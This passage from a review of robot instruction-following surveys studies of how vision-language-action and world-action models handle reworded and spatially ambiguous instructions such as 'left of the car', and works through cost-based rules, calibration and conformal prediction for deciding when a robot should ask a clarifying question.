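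Fang and colleagues then asked for different, feasible tasks in the same layouts. Across four sets of such tasks, π0.5 touched the requested object in 31% of runs and the object from its original training task in 66%. It completed the requested task in 13% of runs and the original task in 61%. In the spatial set, removing the original object raised the three policies' average success from 20% to 40%, so its presence had been causing failures.

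World-action models (WAMs) have the same problem. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) tested two VLAs and two WAMs by changing the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs, and the two VLAs did much the same on real robots. Yet a simple classifier could identify the newly named object from the policies' internal states, so the policies had encoded the new target even though it didn't control the arm.

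Instructions do affect what these policies do. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the Goal suite fell from 98% to 12%. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that altered instructions on that suite often triggered another movement from training instead of the one requested. A policy that works this way would respond to "left of the car" with a movement it had learned for similar words, and would adopt whatever frame of reference the labeller had used.

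Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested direction words more directly, with short commands such as moving an object to the left or lowering it. They trained a small VLA on these commands, then changed only the picture. With the matching picture, the arm moved in the commanded direction in 98% of 100 cases. With no picture, it did so in 63%, and with a picture from a recording of the opposite movement, in 35%. Random movement would give 50%, so the arm often followed the picture instead of the word.

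Fang and colleagues' partial remedy runs the policy twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the movement generated with the instruction, a₀ is the movement generated without it, and ω sets how strongly the instruction affects the result. With a separately trained model supplying a₀, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46% of runs, up from 31%. But for a spatial phrase, this method would only strengthen whichever frame of reference the policy had already learned.

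More varied training can help too. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) raised π0.5's success on new tasks in familiar layouts from 0% to 90% by training it on a single task, but only to 28% by training it on several.

### Rewording the instruction

A policy that has learned particular sentences may fail on a reworded one, even when the meaning and the frame of reference stay the same. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with paraphrases, which lowered the success rates of seven VLAs by 22 to 52 percentage points. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), newer policies' success rates on those paraphrases still ranged from 51% to 82%.

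In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much each policy relied on its instruction by replacing it with one for another task. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT still picked up the right bowl for the original task 74% of the time. On the Goal suite, all three policies they tested scored zero. Paraphrases clearly reduced performance only where a policy depended heavily on the wording. A policy can therefore seem robust to rewording because it isn't using the instruction.

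The original OpenVLA did depend on the words, and rewording the instructions cut its success on the Spatial suite from 86% to 48%. After further training on paraphrases, it succeeded 84% of the time with reworded instructions and still almost always failed when given the wrong instruction. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and one of the researchers judged that about a third of those tested changed the task, but excluding these didn't materially affect the results.

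Training a policy on paraphrases teaches it to make the same movement when an instruction is reworded. This doesn't resolve frame ambiguity, because the same instruction can require different movements depending on which frame of reference is intended.

When a robot fails after an instruction is reworded, the cause can also be how the arm carried out the task. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) replaced the reference object's name with synonyms and found that the policy could still choose the right object but fail to finish the task. The cup's final position may not show this, so it helps to also record which object the robot reached for.

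### Same goal, different words

Abbas and colleagues' study is the closest look at how WAMs handle spatial relations. They tested Cosmos3 Nano, Cosmos3 Edge and FLUX 3 Action in four simulated tabletop scenes. There were twelve goals, each with three wordings and eight starting arrangements, which makes 864 runs across the three policies. For one goal, the wordings were, in shortened form:

- **Direct:** put the mustard to the right of the raisin box.
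- **Target first:** move the mustard so that the mustard is to the right of the box.
- **Reference first:** move the mustard so that the box is to the left of the mustard.

All three describe the same movement, and the scoring always used the robot's own left and right. A run counted as a stable placement if the target object stayed in the requested place for one second while supported, almost still and free of the gripper.

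On average, the policies reached a stable placement 12.2 percentage points less often with reference-first wording than with target-first wording (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). The gap varied widely between goals. The next table shows the three policies' combined successes out of 24 for each of the five goals that involved a horizontal direction and weren't already met at the start.

| Goal | Direct | Target first | Reference first |
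|---|---|---|---|
| mustard right of box | 19 | 20 | 2 |
| cube left of bowl | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| cube in front of bowl | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| cube behind bowl | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| butter left of box | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The collapse on the mustard goal would make sense if the policies followed the direction word and ignored which object it described, because the reference-first sentence contains "left" and the mustard was already on the left. But they didn't do this consistently. FLUX put the cube to the left of the bowl in four of eight runs when the sentence said "right", and in only one of sixteen when it said "left".

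The seven reference-first successes for "cube behind bowl" all came from Nano, and at least one was spurious. In that trial, Nano picked up the bowl and left the cube on the table, which put the cube behind the bowl. The scoring checked where the objects were relative to each other, but not which one the robot had moved. The robot at the table could likewise put the cup on the correct side of the car by moving the car.

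Abbas and colleagues found that placements often didn't last. With each scene weighted equally, 43.2% of runs reached a stable placement at some point, but only 21.8% had one at the end. Three of the twelve goals were already met before the robot moved, so it could have succeeded by doing nothing. Only 97 of the 216 runs with those goals met the conditions in the final second.

### Does the language model misread the sentence?

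Abbas and colleagues tested each policy's language model separately to find out whether the problem lay in understanding the instruction. The model had to name the object to move, the reference object and the relation the instruction asked for. The table compares each model's scores on ten goals with what the robot did when given the reference-first mustard instruction.

| Policy | Understood, target first | Understood, reference first | Mustard placed, reference first |
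|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 |
| Edge | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 8 |
| FLUX | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 8 |

FLUX's language model reversed the spatial relation in all six of its errors. It took "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle" to mean that the mustard should go on the left. This misreading may explain some of FLUX's behaviour.

It can't explain Nano's, because Nano's language model understood every written instruction, including the one on which the robot failed all eight times. Adding camera pictures and descriptions of the viewpoints lowered the model's reference-first accuracy to 90%, but none of the new errors involved the mustard. As in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the policy could interpret an instruction correctly and still make the wrong movement.

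Abbas and colleagues also checked whether the video that a WAM predicts can be used to anticipate mistakes. They had two VLMs label one predicted clip from each run. The VLMs agreed on the final spatial relation in only 20% of clips, and their labels didn't help predict errors. Each clip covered about two seconds at most, and most seemed to show only upward motion, so many probably ended before the object was near its destination. The labels may also have been poor, since no person checked them.

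The study varied the wording but always used the robot's frame of reference. Describing the box as "left of the mustard" changes which object the sentence is about, but "left" still means the robot's left. The study did not test what these policies would do if a person across the table said "left" and meant their own left.

The results allow a limited inference about the policies' default frame of reference. Nano moved the mustard to the robot's right in all eight target-first runs, although the mustard had started on the robot's left. A policy that consistently took "right" to mean the right of someone facing the robot would have left it there. But no policy moved the butter to the left of the box in 72 runs, which could be because the policies used the opposite frame, ignored the instruction, or failed to move the butter properly.

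### What people leave unsaid

The instructions in these tests are more explicit than everyday speech. For *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 students videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks and asked how they would request the same result from another person. The 750 answers averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one step and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more. As the number of steps rose, the students more often described them as a group, as in "put all the black objects in the bin". The share of steps they mentioned separately fell from 100% to 21%, and the share of actions, objects and destinations they named outright fell from 89% to 27%.

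Xu and Wu then gave two VLAs and Cosmos3 Edge instructions that left out different kinds of information, across 120 tasks. These are π0.5's results when the instruction still listed each step separately:

| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| names every action, object and destination | 38.0% |
| describes objects in a way that depends on the scene | 35.2% |
| leaves out objects or destinations | 26.9% |
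| gives only the purpose, such as wanting objects sorted by colour | 22.8% |

The policies did fairly well when the scene contained the missing detail, and much worse when they had to work out the task itself. Even complete instructions worked better when the researchers gave them one step at a time instead of all together. On tasks with several steps, this raised the success rate of π0-FAST, the weakest of the three policies, from 8.2% to 19.5%.

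Xu and Wu's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the frame unstated, because they treat "the left bin" as a direct name and "the bin on the left" as dependent on the scene, although both require a viewpoint. The small loss for descriptions that depend on the scene is therefore not evidence that an unstated frame causes little trouble. The participants also weren't facing the robot across a table when they wrote, so the study doesn't measure how often people in that position would leave out "my" or "your".

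### Pointing instead of describing

If a policy handles spatial phrases badly, the person could point instead. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) lets the user tap an object in the robot's camera image on a tablet. Segmentation software outlines the object and tracks it as it moves, and the policy receives the outline as an extra input. The user can combine the tap with words such as "pick up this block" or use the tap alone. A tap marks a place in the image, so it doesn't depend on whose left is meant.

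Yanagida and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. The next table gives successes for instructions that combined familiar words in new ways. The first results column is for a policy they trained only on language, and the others are for a single policy that accepts words, taps or both.

| Task | Words only | Words and tap | Tap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up one of several coloured blocks | 2 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
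| put a block in one of a row of identical bowls | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The language-only policy learned "from the left" with blocks but rarely applied it correctly in the bowl task. In training, people had counted blocks from the left but bowls only from the right. When asked for a bowl counted from the left, the policy succeeded in one of 15 attempts. It seems to have tied the phrase to the block task instead of learning a general direction.

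*Point What You Mean* (2025) supports the view that the weakness often lies in turning understanding into movement. In its examples, VLMs found the target from a detailed description 60–70% of the time, while VLAs that relied on text succeeded 25% of the time.

Teaching the policy to use taps made it worse at following instructions given in words alone. On instructions like those in training, its success rate fell from 71% to 29% with the blocks and from 80% to 40% with the bowls. Yanagida and colleagues didn't test whether users find tapping easier than describing.

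A tap resolves the frame ambiguity only if it marks the destination. If the person taps the car and says "put the cup to the left of this", the robot knows which car they mean but not which side they mean by "left". They would have to tap the empty spot, but the system outlines objects, such as a bowl or a basket, and not places on a bare table. The person could instead put a saucer where the cup should go and tap that.

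### The same words with different frames

No published study appears to have tested a VLA or a WAM on the same words with different intended frames of reference. Chen and colleagues came closest with AlloEgo-VLM, but that system isn't a VLA and its tests had no speaker. Abbas and colleagues plan a benchmark that explicitly defines robot-, camera- and object-relative frames, and they want to extend their comparison to VLAs.

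Such a test would have to give the policy information about which frame the speaker meant. If the pictures and the sentence stay the same when the speaker changes, the policy has no basis for moving differently. The speaker would have to be visible to a camera, or the robot would need their position or a record of earlier instructions as an extra input. Researchers could then record whether the cup ends up behind the bumper, in front of the bonnet or beside the car's door, instead of only marking the run right or wrong. They could also run each scene with "right" in place of "left" to distinguish a policy that tends to use one frame from one that always goes to the same place.

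## When asking is worth its cost

When neither the scene nor the conversation shows whose "left" a speaker meant, a robot can ask. One policy would be to ask whenever an instruction has two readings. The argument for it has five premises:

1. The instruction has two readings.
2. The readings put the cup in different places.
3. The robot has no good reason to prefer one of them.
4. A cup in the wrong place is a costly mistake.
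5. A question costs the speaker almost nothing.

If all five are true, the robot should ask. But an instruction can have two readings while any of the other premises is false.

The readings may coincide, as they do for "left of the ball" when the person stands beside the robot. The robot can check for this before it asks.

One reading of an instruction may be much more likely than the other. In *Perspective-Corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human–Robot Interaction* (Liu, Xiao and Chen, 2022), 130 people told a partner across a table which object to pick up. When they described its position relative to an object with a front, such as a toy car, 90.5% of 200 phrases used that object's own front and sides. When the reference object had no front, 67% of 144 phrases used the speaker's viewpoint and 20% used the partner's. These figures combine all direction words, so they may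 overstate how often "left of the car" means the car's own left. The participants also probably spoke Mandarin, since the researchers work in Nanjing.

The mistake may be easy to undo. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (*Act or Clarify?*, 2026) asked 118 people how they would respond to requests where a mistake meant, for example, opening the wrong kitchen cabinet or breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings for asking a clarification question were about 20 points out of 100 higher with two possible actions than with one, but rose no further with three. They were 4.5 points higher when a mistake was more serious. That difference looks small partly because the average includes requests with only one possible action, where there was nothing to clarify.

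Finally, questions can tire people. Participants in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) found a robot that asked about their goals helpful, but slightly distracting and not very comfortable to deal with. Among household users in *EgoAsk* (2026), one enjoyed "chatting while working", another found the many detailed questions "a bit disruptive", and a third had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first.

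People don't always mind a robot's questions. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a robot simple concepts. They preferred the versions that asked questions to the one that never did, and found them more intelligent and easier to teach. But someone who wants a robot to move a cup may not expect questions the way a teacher does.

Many questions are also unnecessary. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared a program that always asked with one that asked only when it expected the answer to improve its plan enough to justify asking. On simulated cooking tasks, the selective program satisfied about as many of the user's preferences while asking one eleventh as many questions. A language model played the user, so the result doesn't show how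 real people would react to either program.

### The decision rule

Suppose the robot's likeliest reading is right with probability p, a mistake costs C and a question costs c. If the robot acts, its expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it asks and the answer is always right, the cost is c. It should therefore ask when

(1 − p)C > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/C.

Costs can be in seconds of the person's time. If a question takes 5 seconds, the thresholds are:

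| Cost of a mistake | Example | Ask when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | the person slides the cup across | 0.50 |
| 30 s | the robot has to move the cup again | 0.83 |
| 600 s | the cup spills and someone has to clean up | 0.99 |

If an instruction has only two readings, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so the robot should never ask for clarification when a mistake wastes 10 seconds or less.

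Liu and colleagues' percentages can serve as rough values of p. For the car, p is about 0.9 for the object-centred reading. If a mistake wastes 30 seconds, acting on that reading wastes 3 seconds on average, so the robot should go ahead. If a mistake wastes 600 seconds, acting wastes about 57 on average, so the robot should ask. For a ball, p is about 0.67 for the speaker's viewpoint, and the robot should ask in both cases. Li and colleagues' counts are less useful because so many of their instructions didn't state the viewpoint.

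The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) uses the general version, in which an agent estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its action. The agent asks the most useful question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives similar thresholds for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking a needless question, so the robot executes only if the probability that the instruction is clear is above 5/6. The formula above would give 4/5. Derner's threshold is higher because there is no penalty for asking about an instruction that really is ambiguous. If the risk is instead that the instruction is unsafe, the penalty for executing it is 20 and the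 threshold rises to 18/19.

That choice brings back part of the argument for always asking. Derner counts an instruction as ambiguous if it has several admissible readings that lead to different actions, and asking then always carries the smallest penalty. The robot's decision depends on whether "left of the car" is ambiguous, but not on whether one reading is nine times more likely than another.

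The cost of a question also varies. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), it is high just after the robot asks a question, then falls steadily to a minimum, which stops the robot from asking several questions in a row. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention, so a question about the cup may delay a more important one. In *Ask When It Pays*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) penalize navigation agents more for questions whose answers help more, so the penalty reflects the agent's dependence on the person more than the person's annoyance.

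Some scores don't account for how much harm a mistake does. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that asks one question at every step can't score above 0.5, even if it never makes a mistake, while one that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6. That ranking might be reasonable when the robot is handling an empty plastic cup, but not when the cup is full and beside a laptop.

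### When the answer may be wrong

A person may mishear the question, or the robot may misunderstand the reply. If the robot ends up with the right reading with probability q after asking, the expected cost of asking is c + (1 − q)C. Asking is then worthwhile when

p < q − c/C.

With q = 0.95, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.78 for a 30-second mistake, and from 0.99 to 0.94 for a 600-second one. When mistakes waste a lot of time, the reliability of the answer matters far more than the five seconds spent asking.

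*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works out a related threshold for a robot that has failed at a task and must guess why. A wrong repair carries a penalty of 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. The robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 0.59 chance of being right. The simpler formula gives 0.50 because it counts unhelpful replies, such as "hard to say from here", as wrong, but the robot can ignore them and use its own guess. The threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

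The value of q depends on the robot as well as the person. Pathak and Krishna used a scripted stand-in for the person, which at first named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options. They then replaced those answers with more natural ones, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Accuracy at identifying the cause fell from 79% to 54% for one of the four models tested this way and from 77% to 48% for another. It changed little for the other two.

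At the table, q is low if the robot often miscalculates where the person's left is, even when the person clearly says "my left". With an answer such as "by the rear bumper", the robot doesn't have to convert between viewpoints, provided it can recognise the bumper.

### One answer for many instructions

A question can also establish a convention, such as "left always means my left". Suppose the convention will settle n instructions, and without it the robot would make the same guess each time. Guessing then costs n(1 − p)C on average, while asking once still costs c. If answers are reliable, the robot should ask when

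p < 1 − c/(nC).

If each mistake wastes 30 seconds and the convention will apply to 20 instructions, the threshold is 0.99, the same as for a single 600-second mistake. This favours asking once, near the start, while many instructions remain. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* also cites a 2026 study by Gulati and colleagues, which found that a clarification's value depends on when it arrives. Once the robot has put down the cup, the answer can no longer prevent the mistake.

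The formula overstates the benefit of asking if the robot learns from corrections. A person who sees the cup by the bonnet may say, "No, my left," which teaches the robot the same convention after one mistake. The threshold then drops back to about 0.83. An early question is most useful when mistakes would go unnoticed or the robot wouldn't learn from them.

The benefit of asking also depends on how long the speaker keeps using the same frame of reference. People can change frames between direction words or during a task, so when the robot estimates this benefit, it should count only the instructions that the answer is likely to cover. If it misunderstands the answer, it may get all of those instructions wrong.

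### Where the probability comes from

The rule's most demanding assumption is that p is *calibrated*, meaning that when the robot assigns readings a probability of 0.9, about 90% of them are right. Suppose the robot assigns 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time. If a mistake wastes 30 seconds, the robot calculates an expected loss of 1.5 seconds from acting, so it doesn't ask. It actually loses 9 seconds on average, which is longer than asking would have taken.

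A model's stated confidence may be useless for deciding when to ask. On failed grasps, Pathak and Krishna found that one VLM always gave a confidence of 50 out of 100. Another always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause couldn't be determined. They recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy instead. For frames of reference, a robot could record how often it has correctly interpreted each user's "left".

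Another way to estimate p is to ask a model the same thing ten times and count its answers, but Derner found that the ten answers often agree. Calibration then gives every unanimous vote the same probability, whether the instruction is easy or hard. If that probability is below the threshold, the robot won't execute even a clear instruction. This happened with two of the six model configurations Derner tested. Combining the votes with separate scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem.

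Stating the costs in a prompt isn't a reliable substitute for calculating the threshold. Derner cites studies in which language models that were told the penalty for errors barely changed how often they declined to answer, or changed it in the right direction but by too little.

The rule also assumes that someone is available to answer, that every wrong reading is equally harmful, and that one scale can measure both spilt tea and interrupted work. If some mistakes are more harmful than others, the robot can multiply the harm of each by its probability and compare the totals. The user or designer has to judge how irritation compares with damage.

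### Looking again, speaking up and starting slowly

A robot can sometimes get the information it needs without asking. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, distinguish between facts missing from the robot's view and facts about what the user wants. The robot can find the missing facts by moving its camera, but only the user can tell it what they want.

They tested each of four methods once in each of nine tabletop scenes. Their own method, which could move the camera and ask questions, found the right object every time. Two methods that could ask but not move the camera succeeded in the seven scenes where the requested object was in view and failed in the two where it wasn't. Looking spares the person an interruption, but it isn't always quicker than asking. In one scene, the robot needed 16 new views to tell two volumes of a book apart, while the methods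 that asked needed one question.

If the object is a chair instead of the car, another camera view can show which way the chair faces. The robot can then compute the chair's own left, and may find that two readings of the instruction coincide. The extra view can't show whether the speaker meant the chair's left or their own. Looking at the speaker can help more, because they may be pointing.

| What the robot does | What it can learn | Can it settle whose left was meant? |
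|---|---|---|
| looks at the chair again | where the chair is and which way it faces | no |
| looks at the person | where they are and what they are doing | only if a gesture shows the place |
| says "I'll put it by the bonnet" | whether the person objects | yes, if they are listening |
| points at the spot or moves there slowly | whether the person objects | yes, if they are watching |
| asks | what the person says they meant | yes |

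When the robot announces a plan or starts slowly, the person has to respond only if something is wrong. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026), customers in a mock restaurant had a button to press when a robot waiter made a mistake, and a language model then inferred what had gone wrong. The robot completed 43 of 50 tasks (86%) with the button and 21 of 38 (55%) without it. Average anxiety fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a five-point scale.

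The button accounts for only part of the improvement. It rescued eight tasks, so the robot would have completed about 70% even if nobody had pressed it. The two conditions also had different participants. Some customers didn't notice the robot's mistake, and Terashima and colleagues expect people to miss more mistakes in places where they aren't watching closely.

How often people catch mistakes determines whether starting slowly is better than asking. Suppose p is 0.8, the slow start adds 2 seconds, and the person catches 90% of mistakes at a cost of 5 seconds each. The remaining 10% incur the full cost. The average costs are:

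| Action | If an uncaught mistake costs 30 s | If it costs 600 s |
|---|---|---|
| act at normal speed | 6.0 s | 120.0 s |
| start slowly | 3.5 s | 14.9 s |
| ask | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |

Starting slowly is best when a mistake would have minor consequences, but asking is best when they would be serious. Similarly, on a question-answering task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall when simulated users could correct its answer afterwards.

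After someone objects, the robot may not know where to go instead. If only two places are possible, "No" identifies the other one. With the toy car there are three, so the robot still has two to choose from and should probably ask.

### Wording the question

To avoid repeating the ambiguous word on its own, the robot can mark the viewpoint. *Grounding Spatio-Semantic Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) gives the examples "on my left" and "on your right". "Your left or mine?" works for a ball, but for a car it leaves out the car's own left. The robot can instead ask, "By the bonnet, by the rear bumper, or on the side nearest me?", which covers all three places without using "left". This question takes longer to say, but the person can answer by naming the place directly.

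In Liu and Yang's experiment, a robot using one method asked, "Do you mean the object on the right with a colorful pattern?" The user replied with the name of the medicine they wanted, and the robot repeated the question word for word. With Liu and Yang's own method, the robot offered all the boxes at once, identifying them by their packaging and, in one case, the printed name. The user could answer with a name, so it didn't matter whose left and right the robot had used.

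When the robot can't avoid a direction word, it should usually use the listener's viewpoint. In *The impact of adding perspective-taking to spatial referencing during human–robot interaction*, Doğan, Gillet and colleagues (2020) found that when a robot described objects' positions from the listener's viewpoint, people found the objects faster, chose the right one more often and considered the task easier.

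Liu and colleagues' robot chooses a viewpoint for each phrase instead of always using the listener's. It estimates how likely a listener is to pick the right object from each possible description, based on how often people use each frame for each kind of reference object. Suppose the robot says "in front of the square" to someone opposite it, and people in that position use their own viewpoint 60% of the time and the robot's 40%. The phrase then has a 60% chance of leading the listener to the object in front of the square from the listener's side. The robot compares all its candidate descriptions this way and uses the one most likely to succeed.

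"On your right" is a fairly safe choice because 96% of such phrases in the data referred to the partner's own right. Descriptions with more than one direction should normally keep to one viewpoint. Of 32 descriptions that combined several directions and included an object without a front, 23 used the same frame throughout.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with 72 people who faced a robot and pointed to the object it described. They chose correctly almost 80% of the time, more often than when the robot always used its own viewpoint, always used theirs or picked one at random. If people misunderstood a robot's questions about one time in five, as they did these descriptions, q would be about 0.8. In that case, if a mistake wasted 30 seconds, the robot should ask only when p is below 0.63.

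After the person answers, the robot should say what it has understood. A participant in *EgoAsk* complained that "Okay, I've remembered it" didn't show what the robot had remembered. A reply such as "From now on, I'll take 'left' to mean your left" lets the person correct a misunderstanding before it affects later instructions.

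## Whether present agents notice the ambiguity and ask

The rule for when to ask compares the probabilities of different readings, so it only helps a robot that has found more than one. A robot that finds only one reading of "left of the car" will act on it. Researchers have tested whether models recognise unclear instructions, whether robots ask about them, and whether they hold back when they should. Nearly all of these tests concern something other than viewpoint, such as which of two mugs the person wants.

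### Recognising an unclear instruction

Ding and colleagues tested only whether models recognise ambiguity. A model receives a scan or video of a room and an instruction, and must answer "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". Three trained annotators labelled each instruction while looking at the scan. The researchers kept an instruction only if all three agreed on whether it was ambiguous, and chose the type of ambiguity by majority vote. This makes the labels reliable, but it may have removed some of the hardest spatial cases, where one annotator saw a second reading and another didn't.

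The benchmark also contains 10,480 clear instructions, which are used to measure how often a model mistakes a clear instruction for an ambiguous one. Experts wrote many of them to look ambiguous, for example by asking for "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from five systems not trained on the benchmark.

| System | Several similar objects | Loose adjective | Spatial term | Unclear verb | Clear instruction |
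|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 90% | 97% | 88% | 92% | 21% |
| LLaVA-3D | 60% | 96% | 63% | 91% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28% | 67% | 49% | 23% | 78% |
| Robin3D | 7% | 10% | 5% | 8% | 94% |
| AmbiVer | 54% | 88% | 78% | 59% | 68% |

LLaVA-Video has the highest spatial score only because it labels most instructions ambiguous, including four in five of the clear ones. Robin3D labels almost all instructions clear. Averaging the spatial and clear scores corrects for a bias toward one answer, since a model that always gave the same answer would get 50%. Robin3D averages 50%, LLaVA-Video 54%, LLaVA-3D 59%, Qwen3-VL 63% and AmbiVer 73%.

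Ding and colleagues' own system, AmbiVer, looks for every object that fits the instruction, matches sightings of the same object across video frames, and gives Qwen3-VL a picture of each candidate and an overhead map of the room. Organising the evidence this way evidently helps, though AmbiVer still misses cases such as "the rightmost cabinet".

A second test set, made from seven other indoor and outdoor scenes, is more relevant to frames of reference because 639 of its 742 ambiguous instructions are spatial. AmbiVer scored 71.5% on it, and none of the ten other models scored above 64.1%. A model that always answered "unambiguous" would have scored 64.3%.

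Some of these items depend on whose left the speaker means, but it isn't clear how many. The spatial type also includes "near", which is vague from every viewpoint, and the paper's example of the type is "Move the chair near the table." The prompt also helped the models by warning them that phrases such as "left of" depend on the observer's position. The scenes contain no speaker, so "left of the desk" counts as ambiguous wherever people might be standing. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model would notice that the readings coincide when the robot stands beside the person.

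### Asking first, then moving

A VLA that outputs only movements can't ask questions. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets a robot arm ask questions by connecting a small VLM, which handles the conversation, to a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random ones.

The VLM takes the scene and the instruction as input and outputs a marker that controls what happens next. If the marker means "ambiguous", the arm waits while the VLM asks a question. Once the answers are sufficient, the VLM rewrites the instruction, for example turning "put the fruit on the plate" into "put the apple on the plate". It then outputs a marker to act, or to refuse if there is no apple. An adapter between the VLM and the policy adjusts the VLM's internal representation of the new instruction to fit the camera images, and the policy moves the arm.

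Training takes two stages. The VLM first learns from 1,150 dialogues, which a larger language model wrote from 410 pictures and people checked. The researchers then freeze the VLM and train only the adapter and the policy, using 410 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. When they instead kept training the VLM during the second stage, it lost its ability to ask, and the robot failed completely at the fruit tasks.

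The robot succeeded in 82.7% of 220 trials. The VLA π0 succeeded in 79.1% when it received a clear instruction from the start, and a system that used a VLM 36 times larger to ask questions and π0 to move succeeded in 78.2%. These results show that a robot can ask a question and then act about as well as one that never needed to ask. They don't establish that the new design is better, because the totals differ by at most ten trials.

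The trials don't test whether the robot can tell when it needs to ask. Every trial and every training dialogue began with an ambiguous instruction, so a robot that always asked would have done just as well. Lin and colleagues report that success was nearly the same with clear instructions, but they don't say whether the robot also asked questions about those.

None of the 11 tasks requires the system to work out whose left the speaker means. The instructions leave out which fruit or which colour, and a single word such as "red" resolves the ambiguity. Ambiguity about viewpoint would be harder for both parts of the system. The VLM would have to identify two possible places for one cup, then rewrite the instruction to describe the place in words the policy had been trained to follow. The VLM may correctly interpret "to the left of the car from the person's side", but a policy trained only on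 the robot's own left may be unable to use it.

### Looking, asking or committing

In Liu and Yang's system, a VLM decides after each new picture whether to move the camera, ask the user a question, or commit to an object. Their robot found the right object in all nine scenes and asked three questions in total. The two methods that could ask questions but not move the camera asked eight and nine, and a method that did neither found the right object in only two scenes.

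In five scenes the user named something the robot could check, such as a letter on top of a box, so the robot looked instead of asking. It asked at least one question it could have avoided, when the medicine the user had named was out of view and the robot offered the two boxes it could see before searching further.

No scene in this experiment depends on whose left the user means, so the results don't show whether the VLM would recognise that another picture of the car can't answer that question.

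Zhao and colleagues studied a longer task, in which a simulated agent is told "Find a laptop" and must find one particular laptop in a building that may contain several. The agent can ask four types of question, and a program that has the answer replies. Each type carries a penalty. To set the penalties, the researchers had a language model rate how useful different kinds of information are in 18,385 existing navigation instructions and descriptions.

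| What the agent asks about | Penalty |
|---|---|
| the target's appearance | 0.182 |
| the room or region | 0.162 |
| the route or direction | 0.240 |
| whether an object in view is the target | 0.103 |

A failed search scores 0, and a successful one scores e^(−w), where w is the sum of the penalties, so one question about the route reduces the score from 1 to 0.79. The agent uses a language model to decide whether to ask, move or stop, and doesn't calculate whether a question is worth its penalty. The model's prompt lists the penalties, the number of questions left and what the agent already knows.

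The agent found the target 35.3% of the time when it could ask questions, averaging 3.57 per search, and 20.0% of the time when it couldn't. It adjusted to the difficulty, asking 2.3 questions on easy searches and 5.3 on hard ones. But the penalties reduce its score to 21.4%, barely above the 20.0% it achieved without asking. Zhao and colleagues list a penalised score of 14.2% for the version that couldn't ask, apparently because they penalise it for the full description of the target it received at the start.

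These searches don't depend on whose left is meant either, although some answers contain the word, such as a hint about a room with "the desk on the left at the end of the hallway". The program bases these hints on the view along the route, so "left" presumably means the left of someone walking that route. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents misinterpret such hints.

### Asking when several options remain

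These systems leave the decision to a model's judgement and don't limit how often it acts on a wrong reading. *KnowNo*, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets such a limit. It began the use of conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into sets of plausible answers, to decide when a robot should ask. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect N instructions for which they know the right action. For each one, a language model gives every possible action a probability, and they record s, which is 1 minus the probability of the right action.
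2. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the values of s from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose there are 99 examples and ε is 0.1. Then q is the 90th value. If q is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If its probabilities for the cup are 0.45 for the bonnet, 0.30 for the rear bumper and 0.25 for the side nearest the robot, it keeps all three and asks. If they are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps only the bonnet and goes ahead.

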